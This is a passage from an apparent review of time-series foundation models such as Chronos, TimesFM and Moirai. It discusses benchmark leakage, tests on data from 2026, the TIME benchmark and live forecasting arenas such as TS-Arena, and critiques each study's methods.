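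How the copies are spread may also matter. Eight copies within the first pass were detectable in the largest Chronos model, but one copy repeated over ten passes was not. If that pattern holds, a corpus containing the same dataset under several names carries more risk than the number of passes alone suggests.

The margin is also specific to Chronos. TimesFM 1.0 trained for 1.5 million steps of 4,096 windows each, or several passes over its corpus, and it memorised an exact copy after only about nine exposures. Its pretraining was therefore closer to the level at which leakage would show.

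### Why Moirai seemed to gain so much more

The rain-gauge limits of 5% to 6% look hard to reconcile with the GIFT-Eval comparison, in which the largest original Moirai had less than half the error of the retrained version on some forecasts of Seattle traffic. Differences in the data, the amount of repetition and the measure could each explain part of the gap.

Most daily rainfall readings are zero, and the amount on a wet day is only loosely related to the days before it, so a model would have to remember individual storms to benefit from having seen the data. Five-minute traffic readings follow a similar curve every weekday, so training on a sensor's earlier readings may also help. Chronos had also trained on earlier records from the gauges in its corpus, often going back decades, but a gauge's distant past is of little use for predicting whether it will rain on a particular day.

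The daily datasets in GIFT-Eval fit this explanation. On the daily version of M_DENSE, the city traffic dataset, the original Moirai had higher percentage errors than the retrained one at all three sizes, with 0.58 against 0.53 for Small, 0.78 against 0.55 for Base and 0.67 against 0.63 for Large.

Moirai also repeated some of its training data far more often than Chronos did. Its training ran for up to a million steps of 256 sequences each. The Seattle dataset has about 34 million readings, which exceeds the cap in Moirai's sampling rule, so it should have supplied roughly 3% of the sequences, or nearly 8 million windows. Even if each window had only 200 readings, training would have covered each reading more than 40 times on average. Chronos's training covered each day of rainfall about once.

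The small Moirai trained for only 100,000 steps, so it repeated the data about a tenth as often as a model trained for a million steps. Its smaller gain from overlap may therefore reflect fewer repetitions as well as a lower capacity to memorise. It is the only Moirai that Yang and colleagues were able to test with planted copies. It did not respond to them, which is consistent with its small gain on the Seattle data but does not show whether the larger versions would memorise.

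GIFT-Eval scores complete forecasts of up to 900 steps, which the model makes without seeing any true values from the forecast period. The cross-entropy test instead gives the model each day's true rainfall before it predicts the next day's. Memory helps more in long forecasts, because the model lacks the recent values it would otherwise rely on. A 5% change in cross-entropy also has no fixed equivalent in percentage error, so the two sets of figures can't be put on the same scale.

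Experiments with language models show that the measured advantage of having seen the test data can depend heavily on the metric. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of a 5,000-problem mathematics test. A single copy lowered cross-entropy on the test, in most cases below the level they estimate unlimited training on clean text would reach. But the share of problems solved stayed near the baseline up to 10 copies and jumped only at around 100.

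A single copy of the test had an effect in those language models, but one pass over the rainfall records had no detectable effect in Chronos. The language models trained on every problem in full, and one copy of the test made up between 0.02% and 0.2% of their training text. Yang and colleagues estimate that a single rainfall window makes up about one ten-millionth of a real pretraining corpus. Training for longer on fresh text also weakened the effect in the language models.

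Schaeffer and colleagues found that the gain disappeared when they reworded the problems or changed the numbers. Near-duplicates similarly had no detectable effect in Chronos, but TimesFM did gain from them, so removing only exact copies of the test data from its corpus would leave the test contaminated.

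## Testing on 2026 data: new dates in familiar domains

The simplest protection against direct leakage is to test a model on data that did not exist when its developers trained it. In September 2026, Moghadasi and Ghaderi compared 13 forecasting methods on data from 1 January 2026 onwards. Pretrained models did well on most of the new data. Moghadasi and Ghaderi argue that these models did best on Wikipedia traffic because they had trained on so much of it.

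The test uses seven groups of series from five domains. Three groups are daily, weekly and monthly Wikipedia pageviews, with 500 series each. The other four are 300 hourly weather series, 379 hourly air-quality series, 46 hourly series from the Danish electricity grid, and 29 daily exchange rates against the euro. Moghadasi and Ghaderi fixed the rules for choosing series before seeing any results.

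Six of the methods are pretrained: Chronos-2, two sizes of Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM-2.5, TimesFM-3 and a small Moirai 2.0. Three are trained on each dataset: an LSTM (an older kind of recurrent network), N-BEATS and LightGBM, which combines decision trees. The other four are the classical methods ARIMA, ETS, Theta and seasonal naive forecasting.

Every forecast starts on 1 January 2026 and runs for 48 hours, 14 days, 13 weeks or 8 months, depending on the frequency of the data. The hourly tests cover only New Year's Day and the day after. Moghadasi and Ghaderi also capped the hourly history at 2,016 steps, so it begins in early October and contains no earlier New Year. Chronos-2 accepts 8,192 steps, although they write that no pretrained model can use more than 2,048.

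All 13 methods forecast the same series, so it matters little here that recent data can be easier or harder to forecast than older data, as it was with the rainfall records.

### Where pretraining helped

The table gives the lowest MASE in each class of method. The last two columns show how much lower the best pretrained model's error was.

| Group | Best pretrained | Best classical | Best trained on the dataset | Gain over classical | Gain over trained |
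|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, daily | 0.689 (TimesFM-3) | 0.928 (ARIMA) | 0.870 (N-BEATS) | 26% | 21% |
| Wikipedia, weekly | 1.073 (TimesFM-3) | 1.499 (Theta) | 1.202 (LSTM) | 28% | 11% |
| Wikipedia, monthly | 0.620 (Chronos-2) | 0.746 (Theta) | 0.786 (LSTM) | 17% | 21% |
| Weather | 1.043 (Chronos-2) | 1.191 (ARIMA) | 1.093 (N-BEATS) | 12% | 5% |
| Air quality | 0.895 (Chronos-2) | 1.024 (ARIMA) | 0.903 (N-BEATS) | 13% | 1% |
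| Electricity | 1.155 (Chronos-2) | 1.045 (Theta) | 1.227 (N-BEATS) | −11% | 6% |
| Exchange rates | 2.390 (Chronos-2) | 2.405 (seasonal naive) | 2.539 (N-BEATS) | 1% | 6% |

Moghadasi and Ghaderi pick the winner of each group by average rank, so one extreme series cannot decide the result. Pretrained models won five groups, Theta ranked first on electricity, and no method stood out on exchange rates. The five wins cover only three domains, because three of the groups come from Wikipedia. Choosing the best of six pretrained models after seeing the results slightly favors them, but Chronos-2 alone also had a lower MASE than every classical and trained method in those five groups.

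The largest gain, on weekly pageviews, is 28% over the best classical method but only about 11% over the LSTM. The classical methods were at a disadvantage on this group because Moghadasi and Ghaderi followed the M4 competition and set no yearly cycle for weekly data. The seasonal naive forecast therefore repeated the last week of December until the end of March. An LSTM can learn a yearly pattern if its input is long enough, which may be part of why it did better than the classical methods. On air quality, N-BEATS came within 1% of the best pretrained model, probably too close for the rank test to separate them.

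Theta and TimesFM-3 performed about equally well on the electricity data. Theta had the better average rank, 5.04 to 5.70, but the difference is within the margin of error for 46 series, and TimesFM-3 was about 1% better on weighted quantile loss. The test covered only two days, one of them a public holiday, so a different starting date could easily change the order.

A test for any difference among the 13 methods found none on exchange rates. Most forecasters would expect this, but the evidence is weak. All 29 rates are against the euro, so a single rise or fall in the euro during January affects all of them.

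The pretrained models' 80% intervals contained too few of the true values, a weakness that MASE does not measure. Averaged over the seven groups, they contained only 71% to 75%, while those of ARIMA, ETS and Theta contained 85% to 89%. Pretraining is probably not the cause, although Moghadasi and Ghaderi describe the difference as a split between pretrained and classical models. The intervals from N-BEATS and the LSTM, which were trained on each dataset, also contained only 72% and 75%.

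### One model came out after the test period

Five of the six models were published before 2026, so they can't have trained on the test data. They include TimesFM-2.5, released in September 2025, and Chronos-2, which Ansari and colleagues introduced that October. Moghadasi and Ghaderi write that all six were published before 2026, but the sixth is TimesFM-3, which then led the main leaderboards. Jain and Sen announced it on 31 August 2026, the last day of the longest test window. Going by its release date alone, it could have trained on any of the test data.

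For TimesFM-3, the separation rests on what Google has disclosed. The model card, Google Research's *TimesFM 3.0 (PyTorch)*, lists four sources:

- Wikipedia pageviews up to November 2023
- Google Trends search data up to the end of 2022
- the GIFT-Eval pretraining collection, minus datasets that overlap with fev-bench
- synthetic and augmented data

The GIFT-Eval collection dates from 2024, so none of the named sources of real data extends to 2026. The card gives no dates for the augmented data, which presumably comes from the same sources. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026), which compares TimesFM-3 with classical methods, reports the same cutoffs but takes them from Google's documents, so it does not independently confirm them.

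The scores are some evidence that TimesFM-3 did not train on the test data. Google Research gives the same cutoffs for TimesFM-2.5, which was released too early to have trained on that data. TimesFM-2.5 had a MASE of 0.695 on daily pageviews, 1.089 on weekly and 0.621 on monthly, against 0.689, 1.073 and 0.623 for TimesFM-3. Training on pageviews from early 2026 would probably have given TimesFM-3 a larger improvement. Pretrained models would also keep all five wins if TimesFM-3 were left out.

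### The pageviews in TimesFM's corpus

*A decoder-only foundation model for time-series forecasting* (Das, Kong and colleagues, 2023) describes the first TimesFM's training corpus in detail. The argument that the 2026 data comes from familiar domains starts from that corpus.

| Source | Series | Observations |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia pageviews, hourly | 5.6 million | 239 billion |
| Wikipedia pageviews, daily | 68 million | 115 billion |
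| Wikipedia pageviews, weekly | 67 million | 16 billion |
| Wikipedia pageviews, monthly | 63 million | 3.8 billion |
| Synthetic series | 3 million | 6.1 billion |
| Google Trends, at four frequencies | 22,435 search queries | 0.5 billion |
| Other public datasets | about 219,000 | 0.2 billion |

Pageviews make up 98% of the observations but a smaller share of the training examples. Das and colleagues drew 20% of the examples from synthetic series and 20% each from hourly or faster, daily, weekly and monthly data. They do not give each dataset's share within those groups, but the weekly data came almost entirely from Wikipedia and Google Trends, so about a fifth of all training examples were weekly records of what people looked up online.

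TimesFM also probably trained on earlier data from the same pages used in the 2026 test. Das and colleagues downloaded all pageview data from January 2012 to November 2023 and removed only series with too many zeros. The Wikipedia groups are therefore an in-domain test for TimesFM, starting about two years after its training data ends. Under the fev-bench rules, this would count as leakage. Any advantage for TimesFM could come from patterns it learned from these particular pages as well as from general patterns in pageviews.

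The training mix of the two tested TimesFM models is less certain, because both also trained on the GIFT-Eval collection. TimesFM-3's corpus has over a trillion observations, of which the pageview collection makes up at most 37% if it is still the same size. Google has not published how often training draws on each source.

### Comparing TimesFM with Chronos

Before turning to the corpus, Moghadasi and Ghaderi checked whether the series themselves could explain the gains. They measured how much of each series' variation follows a repeating cycle, and how evenly its fluctuations are spread across slow and fast frequencies, with a more even spread indicating more noise. Neither measure corresponded to the size of the gains. Weather was the most seasonal group, scoring 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1, but had only a middling gain. Exchange rates were as noisy as daily pageviews but had no gain.

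This rules out little, because seven groups are too few for a meaningful correlation, as Moghadasi and Ghaderi acknowledge. They also report zero seasonality for weekly pageviews because they assumed no yearly cycle, and they did not measure the sudden bursts of interest that they describe as typical of Wikipedia traffic.

Their stronger argument rests on comparing the pretrained models with one another. They ranked the six models on each series and compared the average rank of the two TimesFM models with that of the three Chronos models. TimesFM led by 0.53 places on the 1,500 Wikipedia series but by only 0.09 on the other 754. They argue that this comparison isolates the difference in training data, because every model forecasts the same series and the difficulty of the series therefore cancels out.

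The effect is statistically clear but small. They report a rank-biserial correlation of 0.13 in TimesFM's favour, where

$$r=P(L_W>L_O)-P(L_W<L_O)$$

and $L_W$ and $L_O$ are TimesFM's leads over Chronos on a randomly chosen Wikipedia series and a randomly chosen other series. A value of 0.13 means that TimesFM's lead is larger on the Wikipedia series about 56.5% of the time, compared with 50% if the domain made no difference.

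The *p*-value below 0.00001 depends on the 2,254 series being independent. But the daily, weekly and monthly groups all cover January 2026, perhaps for some of the same pages, and one news event can affect many pages at once.

### The other models had trained on pageviews too

Both TimesFM and Chronos were trained on Wikipedia data, although Moghadasi and Ghaderi attribute it only to TimesFM. Ansari and colleagues list 100,000 Wikipedia series at hourly, daily and weekly frequency among Chronos-2's real training data, and the first Chronos corpus included daily Wikipedia pageviews.

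Moirai probably does too. Its original corpus, LOTSA, has three web datasets, and the best-known public web-traffic datasets consist of Wikipedia pageviews. *Moirai 2.0* describes a corpus that includes the GIFT-Eval pretraining collection, which Salesforce built from LOTSA.

The comparison is therefore between models with more and less Wikipedia data. TimesFM's original corpus had nearly 700 times as many daily pageview series as Chronos-2's. If the extra data gave TimesFM an advantage, one would expect it to be greatest on monthly pageviews, which Chronos-2's list lacks altogether, but the results show the opposite. The next table uses the published ranks among all 13 methods, so its figures can't be compared directly with the 0.53 and 0.09. Positive numbers mean TimesFM did better.

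| Group | TimesFM's lead over Chronos, family averages | TimesFM-3's lead over Chronos-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, daily | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Wikipedia, weekly | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Wikipedia, monthly | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Weather | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Air quality | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Electricity | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Exchange rates | 0.5 | −0.9 |

TimesFM has a clear lead on daily and weekly pageviews. On monthly pageviews, its lead is smaller than on air quality, and Moirai ranks first, with Chronos-2 also ahead of TimesFM-3. Moghadasi and Ghaderi are therefore wrong to say that TimesFM is better at Wikipedia "and only there".

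Another explanation is that TimesFM is better at daily and weekly data. None of the Wikipedia groups is hourly, while 725 of the other 754 series are. Comparing models on the same series controls for how hard each series is, but not for a model's strength at a particular frequency. Das and colleagues found that frequency can matter. When they left synthetic data out of TimesFM's training, its forecasts of hourly transformer readings barely changed, but its forecasts of fifteen-minute readings got worse. Their real training data had far more hourly series than fifteen-minute ones. Adding hourly pageviews and daily weather to the 2026 test would help separate the effect of frequency from that of domain.

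TimesFM-3's extra Wikipedia data can also account for only a small part of its gain over classical methods. Its MASE was 6% lower than Chronos-2's on daily pageviews, 3% lower on weekly ones and slightly higher on monthly ones. Chronos-2, which trained on far fewer pageviews, still beat the best classical method by 21% on the daily group and 26% on the weekly one. Those gains could come from the pageviews it did train on, or from general skill with series of this kind. Testing the version of Chronos-2 trained only on synthetic data against the same groups would help distinguish between these explanations.

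Evidence for the familiarity argument is mixed in other domains. Chronos-2 ranked first on weather, which fits the argument because its corpus includes hundreds of thousands of weather series. But TimesFM also trained on a huge amount of gridded climate data, through the GIFT-Eval collection, and did not rank first. The electricity results fit the argument less well. Chronos-2's corpus includes data from smart meters, building loads, solar plants and wind farms, but no pretrained model, including Chronos-2, had a lower MASE than Theta on the Danish grid.

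Chronos-2 also did well at predicting the exchange of carbon and heat between land and air, a subject that, like respiratory illness, was missing from its real-world training data. Ansari and colleagues tested it at 65 measuring sites in the summer of 2020, giving it the actual temperature, sunlight and dryness of the air for the period it was predicting. It had lower errors than XGBoost, a decision-tree method trained on the sites' earlier records.

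The 2026 results make a modest familiarity effect plausible on daily and weekly pageviews, but they do not support the conclusion that familiarity determines where pretrained models outperform other methods.

### Demand for cloud computing

*Performance of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models on Cloud Data* (Toner, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested models on requests to run short programs in Huawei's cloud. The data were 50 series from four data centres, each covering 30 days in five-minute steps. The seasonal naive forecast beat all six zero-shot models in every data centre and at every forecast length tested (30, 96 and 336 steps). The table gives the MASE for 96 steps, or eight hours.

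| Method | Centre 1 | Centre 2 | Centre 3 | Centre 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal naive | 1.88 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 1.30 |
| VisionTS | 1.97 | 1.71 | 1.43 | 1.42 |
| Tiny Time Mixers | 2.28 | 2.40 | 1.94 | 2.37 |
| Moirai Small | 2.66 | 3.64 | 2.68 | 2.61 |
| Chronos Tiny | 5.62 | 4.34 | 2.81 | 2.85 |
| TimesFM | 5.75 | 5.06 | 3.47 | 2.67 |
| Mamba4Cast | 5.62 | 6.72 | 3.99 | 3.92 |

VisionTS, which was pretrained on photographs, did best of the six models because it mostly copied the previous day. In the first data centre, its forecasts had a median correlation of 0.9992 with seasonal naive forecasts. Some other models missed an obvious daily cycle, and Moirai sometimes switched from a sensible forecast to an erratic one when the history moved forward by one step.

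Toner and colleagues conclude that these models do not generalise well to cloud data, but their set-up made the task especially hard. A day has 288 five-minute steps and the models received a history of 520, so they had to detect a daily cycle from less than two days of data. The seasonal naive forecast had the length of the cycle built in. Before testing any model, Toner and colleagues also left out series that were highly random or had little activity, which favours a method that repeats yesterday's values.

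The Huawei study states that none of the models had trained on demand data from cloud computing, but Moirai's corpus contained three cloud datasets. Moirai beat Chronos in 11 of the study's 12 comparisons and TimesFM in 10. In the first *GIFT-Eval* results, on web and cloud tasks, Moirai Large's percentage error was 21% below the seasonal naive forecast's, while Chronos Large's was 33% above it. Familiarity with cloud data may have helped Moirai in both tests. However, VisionTS, which had trained on no time series at all, beat Moirai in all 12 of the Huawei comparisons, so other differences between the models mattered more.

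The Huawei test used early models, in some cases the smallest versions available. Chronos-2 can take in 28 days of five-minute data, and its corpus includes the same three cloud datasets, so these results are a poor guide to how current models would perform.

### Growth and inflation

Economic series are a harder test of transfer because most corpora contain little economic data and the series tend to be short. In *Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting Using Time Series Foundation Models*, Jetwiriyanon, Susnjak and Ranathunga (2025) forecast New Zealand's annual growth one quarter ahead, for the whole economy and three sectors, from 1999 to 2024. They compared TimeGPT and three sizes each of Chronos and Moirai with ARIMA and a persistence forecast, which repeats the last value.

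For the whole economy, persistence had a MASE of 1.01, and ARIMA and TimeGPT both had 1.05. The Chronos models scored between 0.86 and 0.97, which was not significantly better than persistence. Moirai scored between 0.34 and 0.40, which would be a large improvement over persistence if it were real.

The results for the pandemic years make that doubtful. From 2020 to 2022, Moirai Base's average error for goods-producing industries was 2.7 percentage points, compared with 11.1 for persistence. No model could have predicted a lockdown from the growth figures up to March 2020. Memorisation probably doesn't explain the whole result, because Moirai kept a clear lead in 2023 and 2024, when its corpus was complete or nearly so. A mistake that let the actual values into Moirai's input would produce this pattern, although nothing in the paper confirms one. Until someone repeats the test, the Chronos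 and TimeGPT results are more believable than Moirai's. Most of the test period also came before the models' release, so even for Chronos and TimeGPT, the dates don't rule out training on the test data.

Ansari and colleagues' test of Chronos-2 on German consumer prices separates training and test data more clearly. They forecast 110 product groups 3 and 12 months ahead, starting once a year from 2021 to 2025. The only economic data in Chronos-2's list of real datasets comes from the 2018 M4 competition, so the training corpus cannot have included these prices.

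When Chronos-2 forecast each product group on its own, it was about as accurate as ARIMA, ETS and Theta. When it forecast related products together, such as different kinds of food, it did better and beat ETS in most cases. The improvement came from information shared between the price series, which ARIMA, ETS and Theta forecast one at a time. ETS was still the strongest classical method, ahead of a Bayesian vector autoregression that also models related prices together. Ansari and colleagues advise users with short monthly, quarterly or yearly series to compare Chronos-2 with classical methods before relying on it.

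## New datasets and live forecasts: TIME and TS-Arena

Moghadasi and Ghaderi tested models on data from new dates, but many of the series came from sources that developers had already trained on. In February 2026, Qiao and colleagues released TIME, a benchmark made up of datasets that earlier benchmarks had rarely or never used. Other teams collect forecasts before the outcomes exist, so no model can have trained on them.

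### What TIME contains

TIME has 50 datasets and 98 forecasting tasks. The data include free spaces in Singapore's car parks, ocean currents off Australia, American job openings and processor load in Microsoft's cloud.

TIME is less varied than these counts make it look. It treats each sampling frequency as a separate dataset, so the ocean currents appear five times, and the 50 datasets come from 36 named collections. Australia's marine observing programme supplies 39 of the 98 tasks, while healthcare and finance supply three each. Except for readings from factory machines and a metro train's compressor, the data comes from fields that also appear in a corpus such as LOTSA, so TIME is mostly a dataset hold-out.

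Qiao and colleagues wrote software that checks every series and flags those that are too short, have too many gaps, barely change or look like pure noise. It also flags pairs that are nearly copies of each other, and replaces extreme values that are probably errors. The researchers then decided what to remove, with advice from the language model Gemini 3 Pro. For example, car parks that fill and empty together are redundant, but economic indicators that move together belong in the data.

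Removing noise makes differences between models easier to see, so foundation models will probably have a smaller advantage over simple methods on noisier data than they do on TIME.

The forecast lengths follow practical needs. The car park forecasts extend four hours, one day or one week ahead. Hourly wind forecasts also stop at a week, because wind is close to unpredictable beyond that. But GIFT-Eval's long tasks use 720 steps for both five-minute traffic data (two and a half days) and hourly traffic data (a month).

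### Results by task and by pattern

Qiao and colleagues tested 12 pretrained models. Besides averaging over tasks, they grouped individual variables by pattern, because series from different fields can behave alike. They split each variable into a trend, a seasonal cycle $S$ and a remainder $R$, and then measured seven properties. The strength of the seasonal cycle is

$$F=\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{\operatorname{Var}(R)}{\operatorname{Var}(S+R)}\right)$$

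If the remainder has a variance of 2 and the cycle and remainder together have a variance of 10, the strength is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8. A variable counts as strongly seasonal if its strength is above the median for the whole benchmark.

The table gives errors relative to the seasonal naive forecast. The last two columns are for individual variables.

| Model | MASE, all tasks | CRPS, all tasks | MASE, strongly seasonal | MASE, weakly seasonal |
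|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 0.662 | 0.556 | 0.565 | 0.654 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 0.733 | 0.620 | 0.693 | 0.698 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 0.669 | 0.567 | 0.588 | 0.664 |
| TimesFM-1.0 | 0.788 | 0.689 | 0.768 | 0.732 |
| TiRex | 0.683 | 0.573 | 0.627 | 0.674 |
| Moirai 2.0 | 0.703 | 0.588 | 0.621 | 0.677 |
| Moirai | 0.826 | 0.666 | 0.846 | 0.718 |

The newer version of each model did better than the older one. Qiao and colleagues take this as evidence of real progress. This is a good argument, because gains that came only from fitting models more closely to the old benchmarks should not carry over to datasets that those benchmarks lack.

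Most of the progress was on strongly seasonal variables. Moirai 2.0's error was 27% lower than the original Moirai's on those, but only 6% lower on weakly seasonal ones. But the pattern results mainly describe processor loads, because the Azure cloud data supply 4,677 of the 6,625 variables (71%), though only 3 of the 98 tasks. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking changes when variables rather than tasks count equally, and they leave open which weighting is better.

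They also warn that a poor forecast can still get a good score. In one example, TimesFM-2.5 had a MASE of 0.662 although it missed the sharp spikes that were the series' main feature. Models often produce nearly flat forecasts for volatile series, which can also score well.

TIME's only baseline was the seasonal naive forecast, so it shows that pretrained models transfer to new datasets, but not whether they beat a method fitted to each dataset.

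### How long new data stays unseen

Much of the data in TIME is older data that benchmarks had not used before, although Qiao and colleagues describe TIME as free from data leakage. The online shop records date from 2009 to 2011 and come from a well-known public repository. Many of the American commodity series cover the early and middle twentieth century. The newest models in the comparison came out by October 2025, and of the datasets with a precise end date, only the American housing data runs past that month.

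TIME's protection therefore depends on developers not having collected the same data, and some may have collected a small part of it. Qiao and colleagues took cryptocurrency prices from a public website, following the Monash archive's method, so several corpora may already contain earlier years of the Bitcoin price.

Publishing TIME did not affect the 12 models already tested, because their parameters were fixed. Later models could have been trained on it, including TimesFM-3 and Timestral, which went on to lead the ranking. Google's list of sources for TimesFM-3 does not include TIME. Nicolaysen (2026) points out in *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines* that Mistral's repository for Timestral lists neither the training data nor a cut-off date, so outsiders cannot tell whether Timestral was trained on TIME.

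In *TS-ARENA*, Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) raise the same problem with two other benchmarks. TempusBench uses less common datasets, as TIME does, and Fidel-TS regularly gathers new data from sources that require a login, but data from either can still end up in a later training corpus. The same team had already called for test data that begins after every model's training data ends, and TS-Arena is their attempt to provide it.

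### How a TS-Arena round works

TS-Arena is a platform for live forecasts of electricity demand, generation and prices. One of its daily rounds covers German electricity demand and proceeds as follows:

1. At 8:00 UTC, the platform opens the round and provides the latest 1,000 fifteen-minute readings for ten series.
2. Participants have until 8:14 to upload forecasts for the next 24 hours.
3. The platform then closes the round, before the next reading arrives, and rejects late forecasts.
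4. When all the actual values are in, it calculates the errors.

TS-Arena uses forecast preregistration, which means that forecasts are submitted before the actual values exist. A model therefore cannot have trained on those values or on related series from the same hours. The platform also stores every version of the data, because grid operators sometimes correct their figures later. Researchers can then check which data was available when a model made its forecast.

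Meyer and colleagues write that the procedure makes leakage impossible, which is right for demand but may not be for prices. European power exchanges publish day-ahead prices the day before they apply, and the fifteen-minute German price round accepts forecasts until 14:14 UTC. By then, an outside participant could look up many of the next day's prices, unless the forecast period starts after the last published price. The platform's own copies of the models could not look them up, because they receive only the price history.

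### A year of energy forecasts

The main published results come from a replay of 2025 that Meyer and colleagues ran afterwards, not from live forecasts. Each model was supposed to join only from its release date. The replay used 186 series from Germany, Finland and the United States, in 14 daily challenges. Fewer than 186 are independent, because each group of series appears at both fifteen-minute and hourly steps. In total, there were more than 5,000 rounds and 3.9 million values to forecast.

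A model whose parameters were fixed before the test period cannot have trained on it, so a replay prevents leakage almost as well as a live test. But in a replay, researchers can still make choices after seeing the outcomes. Meyer and colleagues left out the series for electricity generated from coal and gas, which have long runs of zeros and sudden spikes and had produced very large errors. They argued reasonably that such series need weather and demand data, but omitting them makes energy look easier to forecast than it is.

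The replay also seems to have broken its entry rule. Chronos-2 came out on 17 October 2025, so it could have entered at most 1,064 rounds by the end of the year (76 days of 14 challenges), but the results list 1,488. The excess is largest in the two Finnish challenges, with 439 rounds where only 152 were possible. Either newer models took part in some rounds from before their release or the counts are wrong. The effect on the scores is probably small, because none of Chronos-2's listed training datasets is Finnish.

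TS-Arena ranks models with Elo ratings, which come from chess. In each round, the model with the lower average MASE beats the other, and both ratings change accordingly. The expected share of wins for a model with rating $R_A$ against one with rating $R_B$ is

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

| Model | Rounds | Elo | MASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 1,488 | 1289 | 0.732 |
| TiRex | 3,319 | 1270 | 0.682 |
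| Moirai 2.0 Small | 1,150 | 1263 | 0.767 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 1,902 | 1240 | 0.747 |
| Chronos-Bolt Base | 5,090 | 1214 | 0.723 |
| TimesFM-2.0 | 5,088 | 1178 | 0.737 |
| Moirai Base | 5,090 | 1113 | 0.753 |
| Seasonal naive | 5,105 | 922 | 0.975 |

By this formula, Chronos-2 should beat the seasonal naive forecast in 89% of rounds but should beat TiRex in only 53%. Every pretrained model ranked above the seasonal naive forecast except VisionTS++, a successor to VisionTS.

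The MASE column lists errors from different parts of the year for different models. Moirai 2.0's Elo rating is 150 points better than the original Moirai's, but its MASE is higher, probably because most of its rounds were in late autumn and winter. Elo avoids this problem by comparing only models that entered the same round.

The ratings come with 95% intervals, mostly 150 to 200 points wide. Meyer and colleagues calculated them by replaying the rounds in 500 random orders, so the intervals reflect how much a rating depends on the order of the rounds, but not how much it would change with different weeks. They meant wide intervals to warn readers about models with short records, but the interval is 183 points wide for Moirai 2.0 Small, which has 1,150 rounds, and 182 for Chronos-Bolt Base, which has 5,090.

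The cleanest comparison is between Chronos-Bolt and the seasonal naive forecast. Chronos-Bolt came out in November 2024, so its forecasts cover the whole year and it cannot have trained on any of the outcomes. Its average error was 26% lower than that of the seasonal naive forecast. On German fifteen-minute data, its error was 60% lower for demand, 25% lower for generation and 20% lower for prices.

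Pretrained models can therefore forecast electricity series well beyond their training dates. But most had trained on plenty of energy data, so some of their advantage may come from familiarity with similar series, which a temporal hold-out doesn't remove. TS-Arena's other two baselines were simple averages, so its results don't show how the pretrained models compare with the models grid operators use.

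### Two other live benchmarks

*Impermanent* (Garza, Rosillo and colleagues, 2026) uses activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Its series count stars (a kind of bookmark), code uploads, proposed changes and reported problems. *LiveHouse-TS* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) covers more fields, from river flow to the Bitcoin price.

| | TS-Arena | Impermanent | LiveHouse-TS |
|---|---|---|---|
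| Source of data | Electricity grids and markets | GitHub activity | 15 public sources |
| Fields | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Pretrained models | 20, counting sizes separately | 4 | 8 |
| Main scores | MASE and Elo | MASE and CRPS | Squared and percentage error, CRPS, Elo |
| Forecast distributions scored | No | Yes | Yes |

All three benchmarks require forecasts before the outcomes exist. In Impermanent, every model forecasts the next period at each cut-off, and the software scores the forecasts as the data arrive. Garza, Rosillo and colleagues want to track how accuracy and rankings change over time, which a fixed test set cannot show. They plan to add other data streams and track the models for longer.

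LiveHouse-TS lists 17 datasets, but its first results, for June 2026, use only ten because the other seven had gaps. Each dataset is a single series or a small group of series. Three of the ten are air temperatures, two of them for Shanghai. The web dataset counts visits to Wikipedia's article on time series.

Wen and colleagues report that all eight pretrained models had a better average rank on percentage error than ARIMA, ETS, a moving average and the seasonal naive forecast. More surprisingly, they found that the live test overturned the usual ranking. By CRPS, Moirai 2.0 came first and Toto second, while Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5, which are near the top on GIFT-Eval, fev-bench and TIME, came last among the pretrained models. They conclude that fixed benchmarks don't measure how well models handle changing conditions.

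The detailed scores suggest a problem with the comparison instead:

| Method | Bitcoin, percentage error | Bitcoin, CRPS | San Francisco temperature, variation in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 1.0% | 0.112 | 27.0 |
| TiRex | 1.0% | 0.118 | 27.4 |
| ARIMA | 1.4% | 0.117 | 25.7 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.5% | 0.100 | 25.7 |
| Moirai 2.0 | 0.8% | 0.008 | 0.7 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 1.1% | 0.010 | 1.0 |
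| Toto | 1.1% | 0.010 | 3.9 |

If a model gave its point forecast as every quantile, its CRPS on Bitcoin would be about the same as its percentage error, which is 0.010 for Chronos-2. The reported score is 11 times worse, so Chronos-2 would have done far better by expressing no uncertainty. The same gap appears for TiRex, TimesFM-2.5 and all four classical methods. These seven have little in common as forecasters, so a real difference in quality is unlikely to explain why they show the gap and the other models don't.

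The temperature column shows the same split. Scores for the seven varied over time by about the same amount, as if one faulty reading or extreme event had affected them all. Scores for the other five varied much less. A likely explanation is that the two groups joined at different times and faced different data, although a scoring error is also possible.

The weekly rankings from late June to late July agree better with the fixed benchmarks. Chronos-2, TiRex, TimesFM-2.5 and TabPFN-TS alternated in first place by CRPS, though three of them had done badly in the overall CRPS ranking. Wen and colleagues also score how stable each model is over time, and argue that stability explains the changed ranking. The temperature figures are one of those stability scores, so they probably have the same fault and do not independently support the explanation.

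### Scoring new data afterwards: carbon intensity in the Nordic countries

Nicolaysen's November 2026 comparison covers carbon intensity, the greenhouse gas emissions per unit of electricity generated. Forecasting it can help people run flexible equipment when power is cleaner. The data come from nine electricity price zones in Norway and Sweden, and each forecast extends 96 hours ahead.

The baselines were two models Nicolaysen had already published for these zones. One is SARIMA, a version of ARIMA with a seasonal cycle, and the other combines many decision trees. Nicolaysen kept their settings and compared them with Chronos-2 and two sizes of Timestral.

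Before running any of the pretrained models, Nicolaysen recorded the design, the analysis code and the rule for interpreting the results, with digital timestamps as proof. This preregisters the analysis but not the forecasts. Some of the test period comes after 15 October 2026, when Mistral released Timestral, so none of the models can have trained on that part. But the outcomes were already known when Nicolaysen ran the models in November, and Nicolaysen writes that the study is "not a live evaluation".

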